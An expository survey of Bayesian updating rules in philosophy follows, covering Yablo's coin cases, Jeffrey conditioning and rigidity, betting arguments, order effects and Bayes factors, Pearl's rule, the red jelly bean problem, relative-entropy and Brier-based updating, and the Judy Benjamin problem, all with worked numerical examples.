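According to Schwarz, Nilanjan Das argues that conditionalising on having learned E conflicts with plausible assumptions about how evidence relates to belief. Since the accuracy and betting arguments favour that rule in externalist cases, Das concludes that they are poor guides to how people should update. An externalist can then keep conditionalising on E itself and admit that this sometimes makes people exploitable, but loses two of the main arguments for conditionalisation.

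Meehan and Zhang also appeal to accuracy, but they add up a rule's expected accuracy over all learning situations, not just one. They consider only rules that are "globally evidentially constant", which means roughly that the same evidence gets the same response in every situation. Among those rules, conditionalisation has the highest total, even when some of the situations lack transparent evidence. This result will appeal to anyone who thinks that the right response depends only on the prior and the evidence, but not to someone who thinks, as Monty Hall might suggest, that the right response to "door 3 hides a goat" also depends on what else one might have learned.

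### Yablo's coins

Yablo's objection to rigidity, that how we learn something can affect what else we should think, is clearest in a case with two coins.

Al and Betty each toss a coin on a stage. You learn that at least one of the coins landed heads. How confident should you be that both did? Yablo compares three ways of learning it:

- A curtain closes before either coin lands. By prior arrangement, a sign appears if at least one coin landed heads.
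- You see the coin on the left land heads, but you can't tell whose it is. A curtain hides the other coin while it is still in the air.
- You see a coin showing heads, the curtain closes for a moment, and then you again see a coin showing heads. It may or may not be the same one.

In the first case, three equally likely possibilities remain, so your credence in two heads should be 1/3. In the second, the hidden coin is as likely to be heads as tails, so your credence should be 1/2. In the third, your credence should depend on how likely you are to have seen each coin. If the chance is 3/4 for each, your credence in two heads should also be 3/4.

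| How you learned it | Al's coin landed heads | Betty's coin landed heads | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the sign | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Seeing one coin | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Two sightings | 7/8 | 7/8 | 3/4 |

There is a 1/2 chance that you saw Al's coin, in which case it certainly landed heads, and a 1/2 chance that his was the hidden coin, which landed heads with a chance of 1/2. So the chance that Al's coin landed heads is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the same is true of Betty's. Since at least one coin landed heads, the chance that both did is 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 1/2.

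Conditionalising on "at least one coin landed heads" always gives the first row. The proposition had a prior credence of 3/4, so conditionalising divides each credence in the table's columns by 3/4, which raises the credence in two heads from 1/4 to 1/3. Yablo thinks this is right only if you learn that the proposition is true and get no clue about how it is true.

Under active conditioning, you consider each thing that the experience might have been showing you and average over them:

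c_new(X) = Σ c_new(the experience shows m) × c_old(X | the experience shows m).

Here m is the most that the experience reveals about how the proposition is true. When you see one coin, you are equally likely to be learning that Al's landed heads or that Betty's did. The chance of two heads is 1/2 in either case, so the average is 1/2. The sign reveals only that at least one coin landed heads, so active conditioning agrees with the ordinary rule there.

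As with the friend shouting over the wind, a defender of the ordinary rule can reply that how you learned something is part of your evidence. In the second case, you learned that the left-hand coin landed heads, and conditionalising on that gives 1/2. Coarsening at random explains the difference between the first two cases. The sign was certain to appear whichever way the proposition was true. But you were certain to see the left-hand coin land heads if both coins did, and had only a 1/2 chance of seeing this if just one did. Seeing this therefore favours two heads, and you can respond to it properly without a new rule.

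Yablo grants that there is nothing definitely wrong with this approach, but thinks it makes conditionalisation less useful. Once we know the right answer, we can nearly always find extra evidence that would have produced it, but a rule should help us find the answer. In the third case, the extra evidence would have to include how the coins looked, how far apart the sightings were, and perhaps much else. Few people have prior credences about two heads conditional on all of that.

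We could restrict conditionalisation to evidence that gives no clues about how it is true. But to check whether a piece of evidence qualifies, we would have to know which credences it should lead to, and that is what we wanted to use the rule to work out. Yablo compares the restriction to a doctor telling a patient who hurts when he moves a certain way not to move that way.

Yablo also discusses an example from Stephan Krämer in which two equivalent sentences seem to support different conclusions. A doctor tells you that your ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is true in exactly the same possibilities as "sprained", but it would probably make you more worried about a break. Suppose your credence in a break was 50%, and you now think the doctor's examination is equally likely to have revealed just the sprain or both injuries. Active conditioning then raises your credence in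 a break to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

Ordinary conditionalisation can't distinguish the two sentences if the evidence is only that what the doctor said is true. It can distinguish them if the evidence is that the doctor chose those words, since a doctor who had seen no sign of a break would probably not have mentioned one. Yablo finds this solution unattractive because it returns to treating appearances, here the sound of the words, as our basic evidence.

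The reply seems convincing for the single coin and the doctor's remark, where a person can easily say what she saw or heard and ask how likely it was. It is less convincing for the two sightings, because you may be able to judge that there is a 3/4 chance you saw Al's coin but be unable to describe what made you think so.

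## Learning without certainty: Jeffrey conditioning

Some experiences change a person's confidence without making her certain of anything she can put into words. Jeffrey's best-known example, from his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The person looking at it gets the impression that it is green, but thinks it could be blue or, much less probably, violet. She also has opinions about whether it will sell tomorrow, which depend on its colour:

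| | Green | Blue | Violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before looking | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Credence after looking | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Credence that it will sell, given the colour | 40% | 40% | 80% |

None of the colours reaches 100%, so she can't conditionalise on any of them. Jeffrey's rule, now usually called Jeffrey conditioning, is for cases where experience changes a person's credences over a partition E₁, E₂, and so on. Her new credence in any proposition X should be

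c_new(X) = Σ c_new(E_i) × c_old(X | E_i),

where the sum covers all the cells. She averages her old conditional credences in X, using her new credences in the cells as weights. Before looking, her credence that the cloth will sell was 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. It falls because violet cloth sells best and this piece probably isn't violet.

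Now suppose the forecaster's friend calls on a bad line. The forecaster thinks she hears "Florida", and her credence in Florida rises from 80% to 90%.

| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| After the call | 67.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

She is still three times as confident in Panama City as in Pensacola, but she is now nine times as confident in Panama City as in Mobile, up from four times. If her credence in Florida had risen to 100%, the rule would have given her 75%, 25%, 0% and 0%, as conditionalisation does. Ordinary conditionalisation is the limiting case in which one cell becomes certain. Because her credence in Florida stayed below 100%, she can also reverse the update. If she later decides that she misheard and returns to 80% for Florida, the rule restores all her original credences.

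She could still conditionalise if she became certain of something else, such as how the voice sounded, but Jeffrey doubted that people can usually find such a proposition. In *Decision*, he recalls walking on Broadway with his wife and seeing a man who turned out to be Mayor Dinkins of New York. Police and cameramen were around, the Jeffreys knew an election was coming, and the man came over and shook hands. By the end they had no doubt who he was. But they couldn't have described the sensations that convinced them, and the clues they could describe were themselves uncertain, since the people in uniform might have been actors. Konek's *The Art of Learning* describes a pathologist who looks at stained cells and becomes 80% confident that they are a certain type of cancer. Her training makes this a reasonable response, even if she can't say which features of the cells she is responding to.

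### When rigidity holds

Jeffrey's rule follows from the probability rules and rigidity. Anyone with coherent credences satisfies

c_new(X) = Σ c_new(E_i) × c_new(X | E_i).

If her credences conditional on each cell haven't changed (a condition called rigidity), we can replace c_new(X | E_i) with c_old(X | E_i), and the result is Jeffrey's rule. So anyone who accepts probabilism must accept the rule in every case where they accept rigidity. It is harder to say when her conditional credences should stay the same.

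In the candlelight case they should stay the same if the glimpse tells her about the cloth's colour and nothing else that matters. If she also notices a stain, her credence that the cloth will sell given that it is green should fall, and Jeffrey's rule applied to the three colours would miss this. (Yablo's coins, in the last section, raised a similar difficulty for conditionalisation.)

Rigidity also holds in only one direction. Her credence that the cloth will sell given that it is violet stays at 80%, but her credence that it is violet given that it will sell falls from 57% to about 10%. She has to decide which conditional credences the experience leaves unchanged.

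Jeffrey borrowed the term "probability kinematics" from engineering, where a kinematic analysis treats the rods in a machine as perfectly rigid. He compared this assumption to a bridge's load limit because it holds only under roughly normal conditions. In *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning*, Richard Bradley argues that a person can change her conditional credences directly, without conditionalising on any fact. For example, the forecaster might look at a chart and come to think that storms hitting Florida are more likely to reach Pensacola than she had supposed, while her credence that the storm will hit Florida stays at 80%. Bradley also argues that a change in what someone believes can give her grounds for changing her conditional credences, in which case rigidity fails. He concludes that conditioning methods are tools that take judgement to use well, rather than valid rules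 of inference.

### The betting arguments

Lewis's Dutch strategy assumes that the forecaster will become certain of "Florida" or "not Florida". Armendt's *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980) adapts the strategy to cases where the forecaster learns something but becomes certain of neither.

In the simplest case, the forecaster plans to lower her credence in Panama City given Florida from 75% to 70%, no matter how confident the call leaves her that the storm hit Florida. A bookie can then use the same three bets as in Lewis's strategy, except that he buys her conditional ticket on Panama City on the condition that his money is returned if the storm missed Florida. He needs this condition because she isn't certain of Florida after the call. She again loses 4 cents wherever the storm went.

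She is harder to exploit if the direction of her mistake depends on what she hears. Suppose she plans to move to 70% if she becomes more confident of Florida, and to 80% if she becomes less confident. Before the call, the bookie doesn't know whether to sell her the ticket or buy it. Armendt's solution is a ticket that counts only if the storm hit Florida and her credence in Florida has gone up. If she will pay 75 cents for it, the bookie can buy it back for 70 cents once her credence has gone up. A suitable side bet again ensures that she loses in every case.

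She will pay 75 cents only if an independence condition holds. Her credence that the storm hit Panama City, given that it hit Florida, must stay the same if she also learns that she will become more confident that it hit Florida. Armendt thinks this condition is plausible for most propositions. For instance, if a coin is fair, the chance of heads on the tenth toss is one half, whatever someone thinks about the coin's fairness after nine tosses.

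But the condition can fail. Suppose the friend lives in Pensacola, and the line is more likely to be clear if the storm hit somewhere else. A clear line would make the forecaster more confident of Florida, and it would also favour Panama City over Pensacola. She should then raise her credence in Panama City given Florida, and the bookie's strategy doesn't work. Armendt concludes that violating Jeffrey's rule leads to a sure loss for propositions that meet the independence condition, but needn't do so for others.

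Skyrms pointed out a connection between this condition and ordinary conditionalisation. Let N be the proposition that the forecaster's new credences in the cells are q₁, q₂ and so on. If she conditionalises on N, her credence in X becomes

c(X | N) = Σ c(E_i | N) × c(X | E_i and N).

If she trusts her future credences, c(E_i | N) equals q_i. By the independence condition, c(X | E_i and N) equals c(X | E_i). The result is Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms argued in 1987 that conditionalisation and Jeffrey conditioning have the same status for betting, as long as each uses the right proposition or partition. This relies on the forecaster trusting her later self, which she shouldn't always do.

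Both she and the bookie must also know in advance which partition the experience will affect. They can't avoid this requirement by choosing a partition so fine that it settles every question, because, as Armendt notes, the independence condition becomes more demanding as the partition gets finer. With the finest partition, Jeffrey's rule would also be useless, because she would have to supply every new credence herself.

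### Does the order matter?

If someone learns two things for certain, conditionalisation gives the same result in either order, but with Jeffrey conditioning the order seems to matter. Suppose the friend makes two remarks on the bad line. The first moves the forecaster's credence in Florida to 90%, and the second moves it to 70%. If we swap the two shifts, she ends at 90% instead.

This looks like a serious fault, since the order in which she heard the remarks shouldn't matter. Rudolf Carnap had already given Jeffrey an answer in letters from the late 1950s. He pointed out that a new credence reflects everything the person knew before as well as what she just learned. So the 70% figure doesn't reflect the second remark alone.

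Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argues that reversing the order of the numbers doesn't give her the same experiences in reverse order. A remark that lowers her credence in Florida from 90% to 70% is strong evidence against Florida, while one that lowers it from 80% to 70% is much weaker evidence, so her friend must have said something different when we swapped the numbers.

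We can measure what each remark taught her by its Bayes factor, the ratio of her new odds to her old ones. (Her odds on Florida are her credence in it divided by her credence in "not Florida".)

| | Odds before | Odds after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First remark, 80% to 90% | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Second remark, 90% to 70% | 9 | 2.33 | 0.26 |

If she hears the second remark first, it multiplies her odds of 4 by about 0.26, which lowers her credence to about 51%. The other remark then multiplies her odds by 2.25, and she ends at 70%, as before. If we had only swapped the credences, so that she moved to 70% and then to 90%, the factors would have been 0.58 and 3.86.

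The philosopher Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule along these lines in 1978:

c_new(X) = Σ G_i × c_old(X and E_i) / Σ G_i × c_old(E_i).

Each cell has a number G_i, which Field defined as a geometric mean of Bayes factors, but only the ratios between these numbers affect the result. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, two updates with fixed Gs give the same result in either order.

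This also works when the two shifts affect different partitions. Suppose one report makes the forecaster 90% confident that the storm hit Florida, and another makes her 50% confident that it hit one of the two middle towns, Pensacola or Mobile.

| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida to 90%, then middle towns to 50% | 48.2% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| Middle towns to 50%, then Florida to 90% | 55.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% | 1.5% |
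| Middle towns first, with the first row's Bayes factors | 48.2% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

The first two rows differ because each shift changes her credences over the other partition. For example, raising her credence in Florida to 90% lowers her credence in the middle towns from 35% to 30%. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that the order of the two shifts makes no difference to the result exactly when neither shift, made first, changes her credences over the other partition.

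Field took his numbers to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the same stimulus would then push a person towards certainty. If the forecaster had recorded her friend's first remark and kept replaying it, her credence in Florida would rise from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 98%. This is clearly wrong. In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* (2022), Wagner complains that the objection led philosophers to ignore Field's result. His earlier paper, *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), had kept the mathematics and dropped the claim about stimuli. A Bayes factor then measures what someone learns from an experience. The forecaster usually learns nothing from the second playing of a recording, so its factor is 1.

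In a later note, Wagner corrects a mistake in a 1988 paper by Jeffrey. Jeffrey wanted a simpler measure than Field's, and used the ratio of the new credence to the old one in each cell. In our example, the first remark multiplies her credence in Florida by 1.125 and her credence in "not Florida" by 0.5. The second multiplies them by about 0.78 and 3. If the remarks come in the reverse order, her credences of 80% and 20% first become about 62% and 60%, which sum to 122%. The other remark then brings them to the correct 70% and 30%, but the intermediate credences are incoherent.

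In Jeffrey's published example, the total was less than 1% too high, and arithmetic errors in the table made the problem harder to see. Once he knew about it, he proposed scaling the intermediate credences so that they sum to 1, but he never discussed this in print. In our example, the scaling gives 51% and 49%, as the Bayes factors did. The ratios now differ between the two orders, though they remain proportional.

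Bayes factors also let us say when two people have learned the same thing. Petersen (2008), in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, describes Wagner's "uniformity rule", on which identical learning multiplies everyone's odds by the same factors. The rival forecaster, who gave Florida only 50%, should therefore move to about 69% after the first remark. If she also moved to 90%, she would be treating the remark as much stronger evidence than the other forecaster did.

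The order of learning is also relevant to how we should respond to disagreement. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider someone who is 40% confident of something and reads a columnist who is 80% confident of it. She merges the two opinions, then uses Jeffrey's rule to update her other credences. If the order in which she reads several columnists shouldn't matter, this strongly favours multiplying her odds by the columnist's, which gives her about 73%, over averaging the two credences, which gives her 60%.

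### Pearl's rule

In 1988, the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different way to describe uncertain evidence. Jeffrey's rule takes as its input how confident a person is in each cell after the experience, while Pearl's takes how likely the evidence would be if each cell were true. Only the ratios between these likelihoods matter, and they take the place of the Gs in Field's formula.

For the friend's first remark, the input to Jeffrey's rule is "90% Florida", while the input to Pearl's is that she was 2.25 times as likely to hear what she heard if the storm hit Florida than if it didn't. For the cloth, the likelihoods for green, blue and violet are in the ratio 56 : 20 : 3. Dividing each new credence by the old one gives these ratios, so we can easily translate between the rules if we know the person's prior.

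The two kinds of input lead to different results for someone with another prior. Suppose a merchant knows that most of his stock is violet and starts with credences of 5% for green, 5% for blue and 90% for violet. If he gets the same evidence, Pearl's rule gives him about 43%, 15% and 42%. Jeffrey's rule with the original numbers gives him 70%, 25% and 5%, so his knowledge of his stock has no effect on his opinion about the colour.

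We have to know what a reported number means before using it, which is not a fault of either rule. Suppose a pathologist reports "80% cancer", and the patient's doctor would otherwise have put the chance at 1%. If the pathologist has already considered everything the doctor knows, the doctor might adopt 80%. If the pathologist means that the slide is four times as likely to look this way with cancer as without it, the doctor should end up at about 4%.

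Pearl's rule amounts to ordinary conditionalisation on an extra proposition that stands for the evidence and has the stated likelihoods. Gyenis (2014) argues more generally in *Bayes rules all* that Jeffrey's rule is a special case of conditionalisation, if the propositions conditioned on can come from a richer set than the ones being updated. This works mathematically, but it doesn't follow that the person had a prior opinion about the extra proposition, and Jeffrey's point in the Mayor Dinkins case was that the person had no such opinion.

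### News about the lighting

Jonathan Weisberg raised a harder problem in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009). Confirmational holism is the view that what an experience supports depends on a person's background beliefs. For example, someone who sees a red-looking jelly bean should become confident that it is red if she thinks the lighting is normal, but not if she thinks the light is red. Giving every experience a fixed Bayes factor ensures that the order of experiences doesn't matter, but it conflicts with holism because her background beliefs can't change the factor. If the factor can vary with those beliefs, an earlier experience may change the effect of a later one, and the order may matter again.

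Even if we accept the second option, rigidity causes trouble later. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that the bean is red and 10% confident that the lighting is tricky, and regards the two as independent. She looks, and her credence in red rises to 95%. Then she learns that the lighting is tricky. She should go back to 50%, since she no longer has reason to trust what she saw.

Jeffrey's rule, applied to "red" and "not red", doesn't allow this. The first two rows here show her credences before and after the update:

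| | Normal light, red | Normal light, not red | Tricky light, red | Tricky light, not red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| After Jeffrey conditioning | 85.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| What she seems to need | 90% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, her credence in red given tricky lighting is 9.5/10, or 95%. This equals her overall credence in red, so learning about the lighting doesn't change it. In the third row, her overall credence in red is also 95%, but it falls to 50% if she learns that the lighting is tricky.

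Konek gives a general proof. If L is irrelevant to H beforehand, then L is equally likely given H and given "not H". Rigidity keeps both conditional credences the same, so L is still irrelevant afterwards. In his example, a woman's left arm starts to tingle and she fears a heart attack. A stranger points out that she has been leaning on her elbow for an hour. Before the tingling, this would have told her nothing about her heart, but now it is a great relief. Konek thinks nearly every experience makes some such fact relevant, because something could nearly always have made the experience unreliable. If so, Jeffrey's own condition for using his rule almost never holds.

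Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to the wrong partition. Rigidity fails for "red" and "not red", but we can use a finer partition. If its cells are the four combinations in the table, and experience gives her the credences in the third row, Jeffrey's rule can then update her other credences. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* also recommends updating particular propositions without assuming that rigidity holds for everything else, though it concedes that the problems with order and inputs remain. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is a problem.

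The finer partition gives the right answer, but the person has to work out for herself how the experience bears on colour and lighting together, which is most of what we wanted from a rule.

She could instead conditionalise on "the bean looks red". If tricky lighting is equally likely to make any bean look red or not, this produces the third row. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, objects that the same problem arises again. She might later learn that someone had given her a drug that made her a poor judge of how things look. If she had regarded the drug as irrelevant to how the bean looks, conditionalising on "it looks red" leaves her unable to respond to this news. Conditionalising on "it appears to look red" doesn't help, because another drug could make her a poor judge of that too. A defender of conditionalisation might say that nothing can undermine our knowledge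 of how things seem to us, but the updating rule would then depend on a substantial claim.

Gallow's own proposal is that experience can provide evidence that depends on a background theory. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the bean is red. If it is tricky, she has no evidence about its colour. When theory t_i would give her evidence e_i, and the theories form a partition, she should adopt

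c_new(X) = Σ c_old(X | t_i and e_i) × c_old(t_i).

In the jelly bean example, her new credence in red is 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, and the third row shows the full result. If the evidence doesn't depend on any theory, the rule is the same as conditionalisation.

This differs from learning for certain that "if the lighting is normal, the bean is red". Conditionalising on that would rule out only the second column and raise her credence in tricky lighting from 10% to about 18%. A bean that looked some other colour would raise it by the same amount, so she would know before looking that she would become more suspicious of the lighting. A bookie could sell her a ticket that pays $110 if the lighting is normal for $99 beforehand, then buy it back for $90 afterwards.

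Gallow's rule is also limited, because it never changes her credences in the background theories. If tricky lighting usually makes things look red, a red-looking bean should make her somewhat more suspicious of the lighting, but the rule leaves her credence that it is tricky at 10%. When she applies the rule repeatedly, the result can also depend on the order in which she receives the evidence. Gallow solves this second problem by having her keep her initial credences, combine all the evidence she has received, and update once on the total.

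Konek looks for a rule that doesn't take a change in credences as given. Jeffrey was content to leave that change unexplained. A pathologist learns how to respond to a slide in the laboratory, and Jeffrey didn't think a theory of rationality could teach her. Christensen objected in 1992 that this view leaves out an important part of what justifies her opinion, since a good response also depends on what else she believes. A tingling arm should worry someone with heart disease more than someone who knows she has been leaning on her elbow.

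Konek's rule, J-Kon, makes this dependence explicit by using a person's estimates of objective chances. It is equivalent to a restricted form of what Jeffrey called superconditioning, in which we model the update as conditionalising within a larger set of possibilities. Facts such as the position of her elbow can therefore become relevant after the experience even if they weren't before. Konek also defends the rule by appeal to accuracy. For any way of responding to experiences that violates J-Kon, there is another that follows it and has greater expected total epistemic value under every possible chance function.

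## Changing credences as little as possible

Jeffrey's rule applies when experience gives the forecaster new credences over a partition, but she might instead learn only that Mobile is now twice as likely as Biloxi, or how likely Pensacola is if the storm hit Florida. A more general approach treats whatever she learns as a constraint on her new credences. Many sets of credences will usually satisfy the constraint, and she should adopt the one that differs least from her prior. To do this, she needs a way to measure how much two sets of credences differ.

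### Relative entropy

The best-known measure is relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(c_new, c_old) = Σ c_new(w) × ln(c_new(w) / c_old(w)),

where the sum covers the possibilities w, and a possibility with a new credence of zero adds nothing. The result is zero if the new credences are the same as the old ones, and positive otherwise. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, treats it as the information that the new credences contain relative to the old. Keeping it low is then a way of not jumping to conclusions.

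If the forecaster learns "Florida" for certain, conditionalising gives 75% for Panama City and 25% for Pensacola, with a relative entropy of 0.223 from the prior. Moving to 70% and 30% is a larger change, with a relative entropy of 0.230. In 1980, the philosopher Peter Williams argued for conditionalisation on the grounds that it changes credences least by this measure. In 1982, Diaconis and Zabell showed that Jeffrey's rule also gives the credences closest to the prior among those the evidence permits, on several measures of closeness.

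For relative entropy, the proof is short. Given any partition E₁, E₂ and so on, we can split the total into two parts:

D(c_new, c_old) = Σ c_new(E_i) × ln(c_new(E_i) / c_old(E_i)) + Σ c_new(E_i) × D_i.

Here D_i is the relative entropy between her new and old credences conditional on E_i. If experience fixes her new credences in the cells, she can't change the first part. The second part is never negative, and she can make it zero by leaving her credences conditional on each cell unchanged. This condition is rigidity, and it gives Jeffrey's rule. If her new credence in one of the cells is 1, the result is conditionalisation on that cell.

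### Adding instead of multiplying

Other measures of change lead to other rules. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, ask which of the permitted credences has the lowest expected inaccuracy by the lights of the prior, using the Brier score. If we score only the credences in individual possibilities, the expected inaccuracy is

Σ c_old(w) × (1 − c_old(w)) + Σ (c_new(w) − c_old(w))².

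The first sum depends only on the prior, so the best choice minimises the second. This also changes credences as little as possible, but it measures change by ordinary squared distance.

The resulting rule adds the same amount to the credence in every possibility in a cell, whereas Jeffrey's rule multiplies those credences by the same factor. Suppose the bad phone line again raises the forecaster's credence in Florida from 80% to 90%. She adds five percentage points to her credence in each of the two Florida towns and subtracts five from each of the others.

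| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi | Squared distance | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | | |
| Jeffrey's rule | 67.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0125 | 0.037 |
| Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0.0100 | 0.067 |

Each rule makes the smaller change by its own measure. But the second rule reduces her credence in Biloxi to zero, although she still thinks there is a 10% chance that the storm missed Florida and has heard nothing about Biloxi in particular. If her credence in Florida had risen to 95%, subtracting equal amounts would have left her credence in Biloxi at −2.5%, so the rule would have stopped at zero and taken the rest from Mobile.

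Unlike Jeffrey's rule, Leitgeb and Pettigrew's can raise a credence from zero, which they count as a virtue. If the forecaster's credence in Florida falls back to 80%, her credence in Biloxi rises from zero to 5%, and she returns to her original credences. But if she became certain of Biloxi while her credence in it was zero, she still couldn't conditionalise.

Their rule also doesn't approach conditionalisation as the evidence gets stronger. If her credence in Florida rises to 99.9%, she ends up with about 70% for Panama City and 30% for Pensacola, rather than the 75% and 25% that conditionalisation gives. Leitgeb and Pettigrew reply that becoming certain is a different kind of learning from becoming nearly certain, because only certainty removes Mobile and Biloxi from the calculation of expected inaccuracy.

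### Levinstein's ghosts

Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, thinks the rule has a worse problem. In the paper's example, you are about to see a car that you are 95% sure is blue, though it might be red. Your credence that ghosts exist is 0.05%, and you think their existence has nothing to do with the car's colour. When you see the car, your credence that it is red rises to 99%. The rule divides the increase equally between "red, and there are ghosts" and "red, and there are no ghosts". Each gains about 47 points, so you are now about 47% confident that ghosts exist. If you had instead become certain that the car was red and conditionalised, your credence in ghosts would have stayed at 0.05%.

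Adding equal amounts can even move a credence in the wrong direction. In Levinstein's other example, you are 43% confident that the president will be re-elected, but only 25% confident on the supposition that unemployment rises. You then become 98% confident that unemployment will rise. Your credence in re-election should fall, and Jeffrey's rule lowers it to about 25%, but adding equal amounts raises it to 44%.

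The rule's results also depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If the forecaster distinguishes a morning landfall at Panama City from an afternoon one, Florida contains three possibilities instead of two. Pensacola then gains only a third of the ten points, even though the time of landfall has nothing to do with the phone call.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew could avoid these results by making rigidity part of the constraint, which yields Jeffrey's rule. But they don't think rationality requires rigidity in general. In their view, a theory of accuracy can determine how best to satisfy a constraint, but not which constraint to accept. Levinstein finds the addition ad hoc, because if accuracy is what matters, a person shouldn't give up expected accuracy just to preserve her old conditional credences. On Levinstein's view, a good measure of accuracy should make preserving them the best choice.

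He prefers the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln c_new(w) if w is the true possibility. To divide 90% between the two Florida towns, the forecaster chooses x, her new credence in Panama City, to minimise

−0.60 × ln x − 0.20 × ln(0.90 − x).

The minimum is where 0.60/x = 0.20/(0.90 − x), so x is 67.5%, which is also what Jeffrey's rule gives. The same calculation works for any two possibilities in a cell, so the ratio of their credences never changes.

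One might reply that the Brier score is fine for judging credences at a single time, and that nobody should use an outdated prior to choose new ones. Levinstein answers with the example of Alice, who uses the Brier score but updates by Jeffrey's rule. A scientist forces her to take one of two pills. The first would give her the credences that the equal-amounts rule recommends in the ghost case, and the second those that Jeffrey's rule recommends. She expects the first set to be more accurate, so she takes the first pill. Yet if an experience made her 99% confident that the car was red, she would adopt the second set. This is awkward, though Alice could say that the experience, unlike the pill, gives her a reason to change her mind.

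### Judy Benjamin

Relative entropy avoids the ghosts, but it also seems to go wrong in a case van Fraassen found. Private Judy Benjamin is lost during a war game. Her Blue Army holds half the land and the Red Army the other half. Each half contains a headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of these four areas. An officer then tells her over the radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. The radio then goes dead. How confident should she now be that she is in Blue territory?

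Conditionalisation doesn't apply, because "the odds are 3 to 1" isn't true in some of the four areas and false in others. Jeffrey's rule needs new credences over a partition, and the message gives her only a ratio. But we can find the credences with the least relative entropy. Let r be her new credence in Red. Changing her credences within Red from 50/50 to 75/25 has a relative entropy of

K = 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.131.

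By the formula for splitting the total, she has to minimise

r × ln(r/0.5) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/0.5) + r × K.

The last term shrinks as her credence in Red falls. Lowering that credence slightly from 50% adds almost nothing to the other terms, so it reduces the total. The total is smallest when r/(1 − r) = e^(−K), which makes her credence in Blue about 0.533.

| | Blue | Red headquarters | Red Second Company | Relative entropy |
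|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | |
| Keeping Blue at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.065 |
| Least relative entropy | 0.533 | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.063 |

Most people think the middle row is right, since the message gives no information about whether she is in Red territory. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area was making her "indulge in wishful thinking". But fear can't explain the effect, because her credence that she is in Blue territory rises by just as much if the odds favour the Second Company area. Odds of 7 to 1 would raise that credence to about 0.58.

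Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, point out that Judy's credence in Blue rises for any odds except 1 to 1. If she knew that such a message was coming and that the odds wouldn't be even, she could predict that her credence would rise. It seems she should then raise it before the message arrives. If she doesn't, she is also open to a Dutch strategy.

Van Fraassen added Williams's reply in a footnote. Suppose the officer is certain that if Judy is in Red territory, she is in the headquarters area. Judy can then conditionalise on not being in the Red Second Company area, which raises her credence in Blue to 2/3. Minimising relative entropy makes this credence approach 2/3 as the officer's odds approach certainty. If it stayed at 1/2 for all odds short of certainty, it would have to jump to 2/3 at certainty.

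This is a reason to let Blue rise, but it doesn't determine by how much. Minimising squared distance over the four areas would raise it to about 0.556. Douven and Romeijn object that the various distance rules give Judy different credences in Red, with no principled way to choose between them. Minimising the expected value of Levinstein's logarithmic score keeps Blue at exactly 1/2 for any odds short of certainty. This is the same as minimising relative entropy with the old and new credences swapped, so reversing the comparison gives the intuitive answer. For shifts over a partition, minimising either version of relative entropy leads to Jeffrey's rule.

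### Adding the report to what she learned

Grove and Halpern suggest that Judy should conditionalise on having received the message. They take it as a true report of headquarters' own credences, not as an order to change hers. To use it, she needs prior opinions about what headquarters might think. They make these assumptions:

- Headquarters has credences over the four areas, and Judy spreads her own credence evenly over what they might be.
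- Headquarters would always have sent a message of this form, with whatever odds it accepted.
- Judy trusts headquarters, so her credence in each area is the average of the credences she thinks headquarters might have.

Under these assumptions, headquarters' view of the odds within Red is independent of its credence in Blue. The message therefore leaves Judy's credence in Blue at 1/2, whatever the odds. This also answers Williams, because Grove and Halpern read a report of certainty as meaning that headquarters' credence is extremely close to 1, which doesn't rule out the Red Second Company area.

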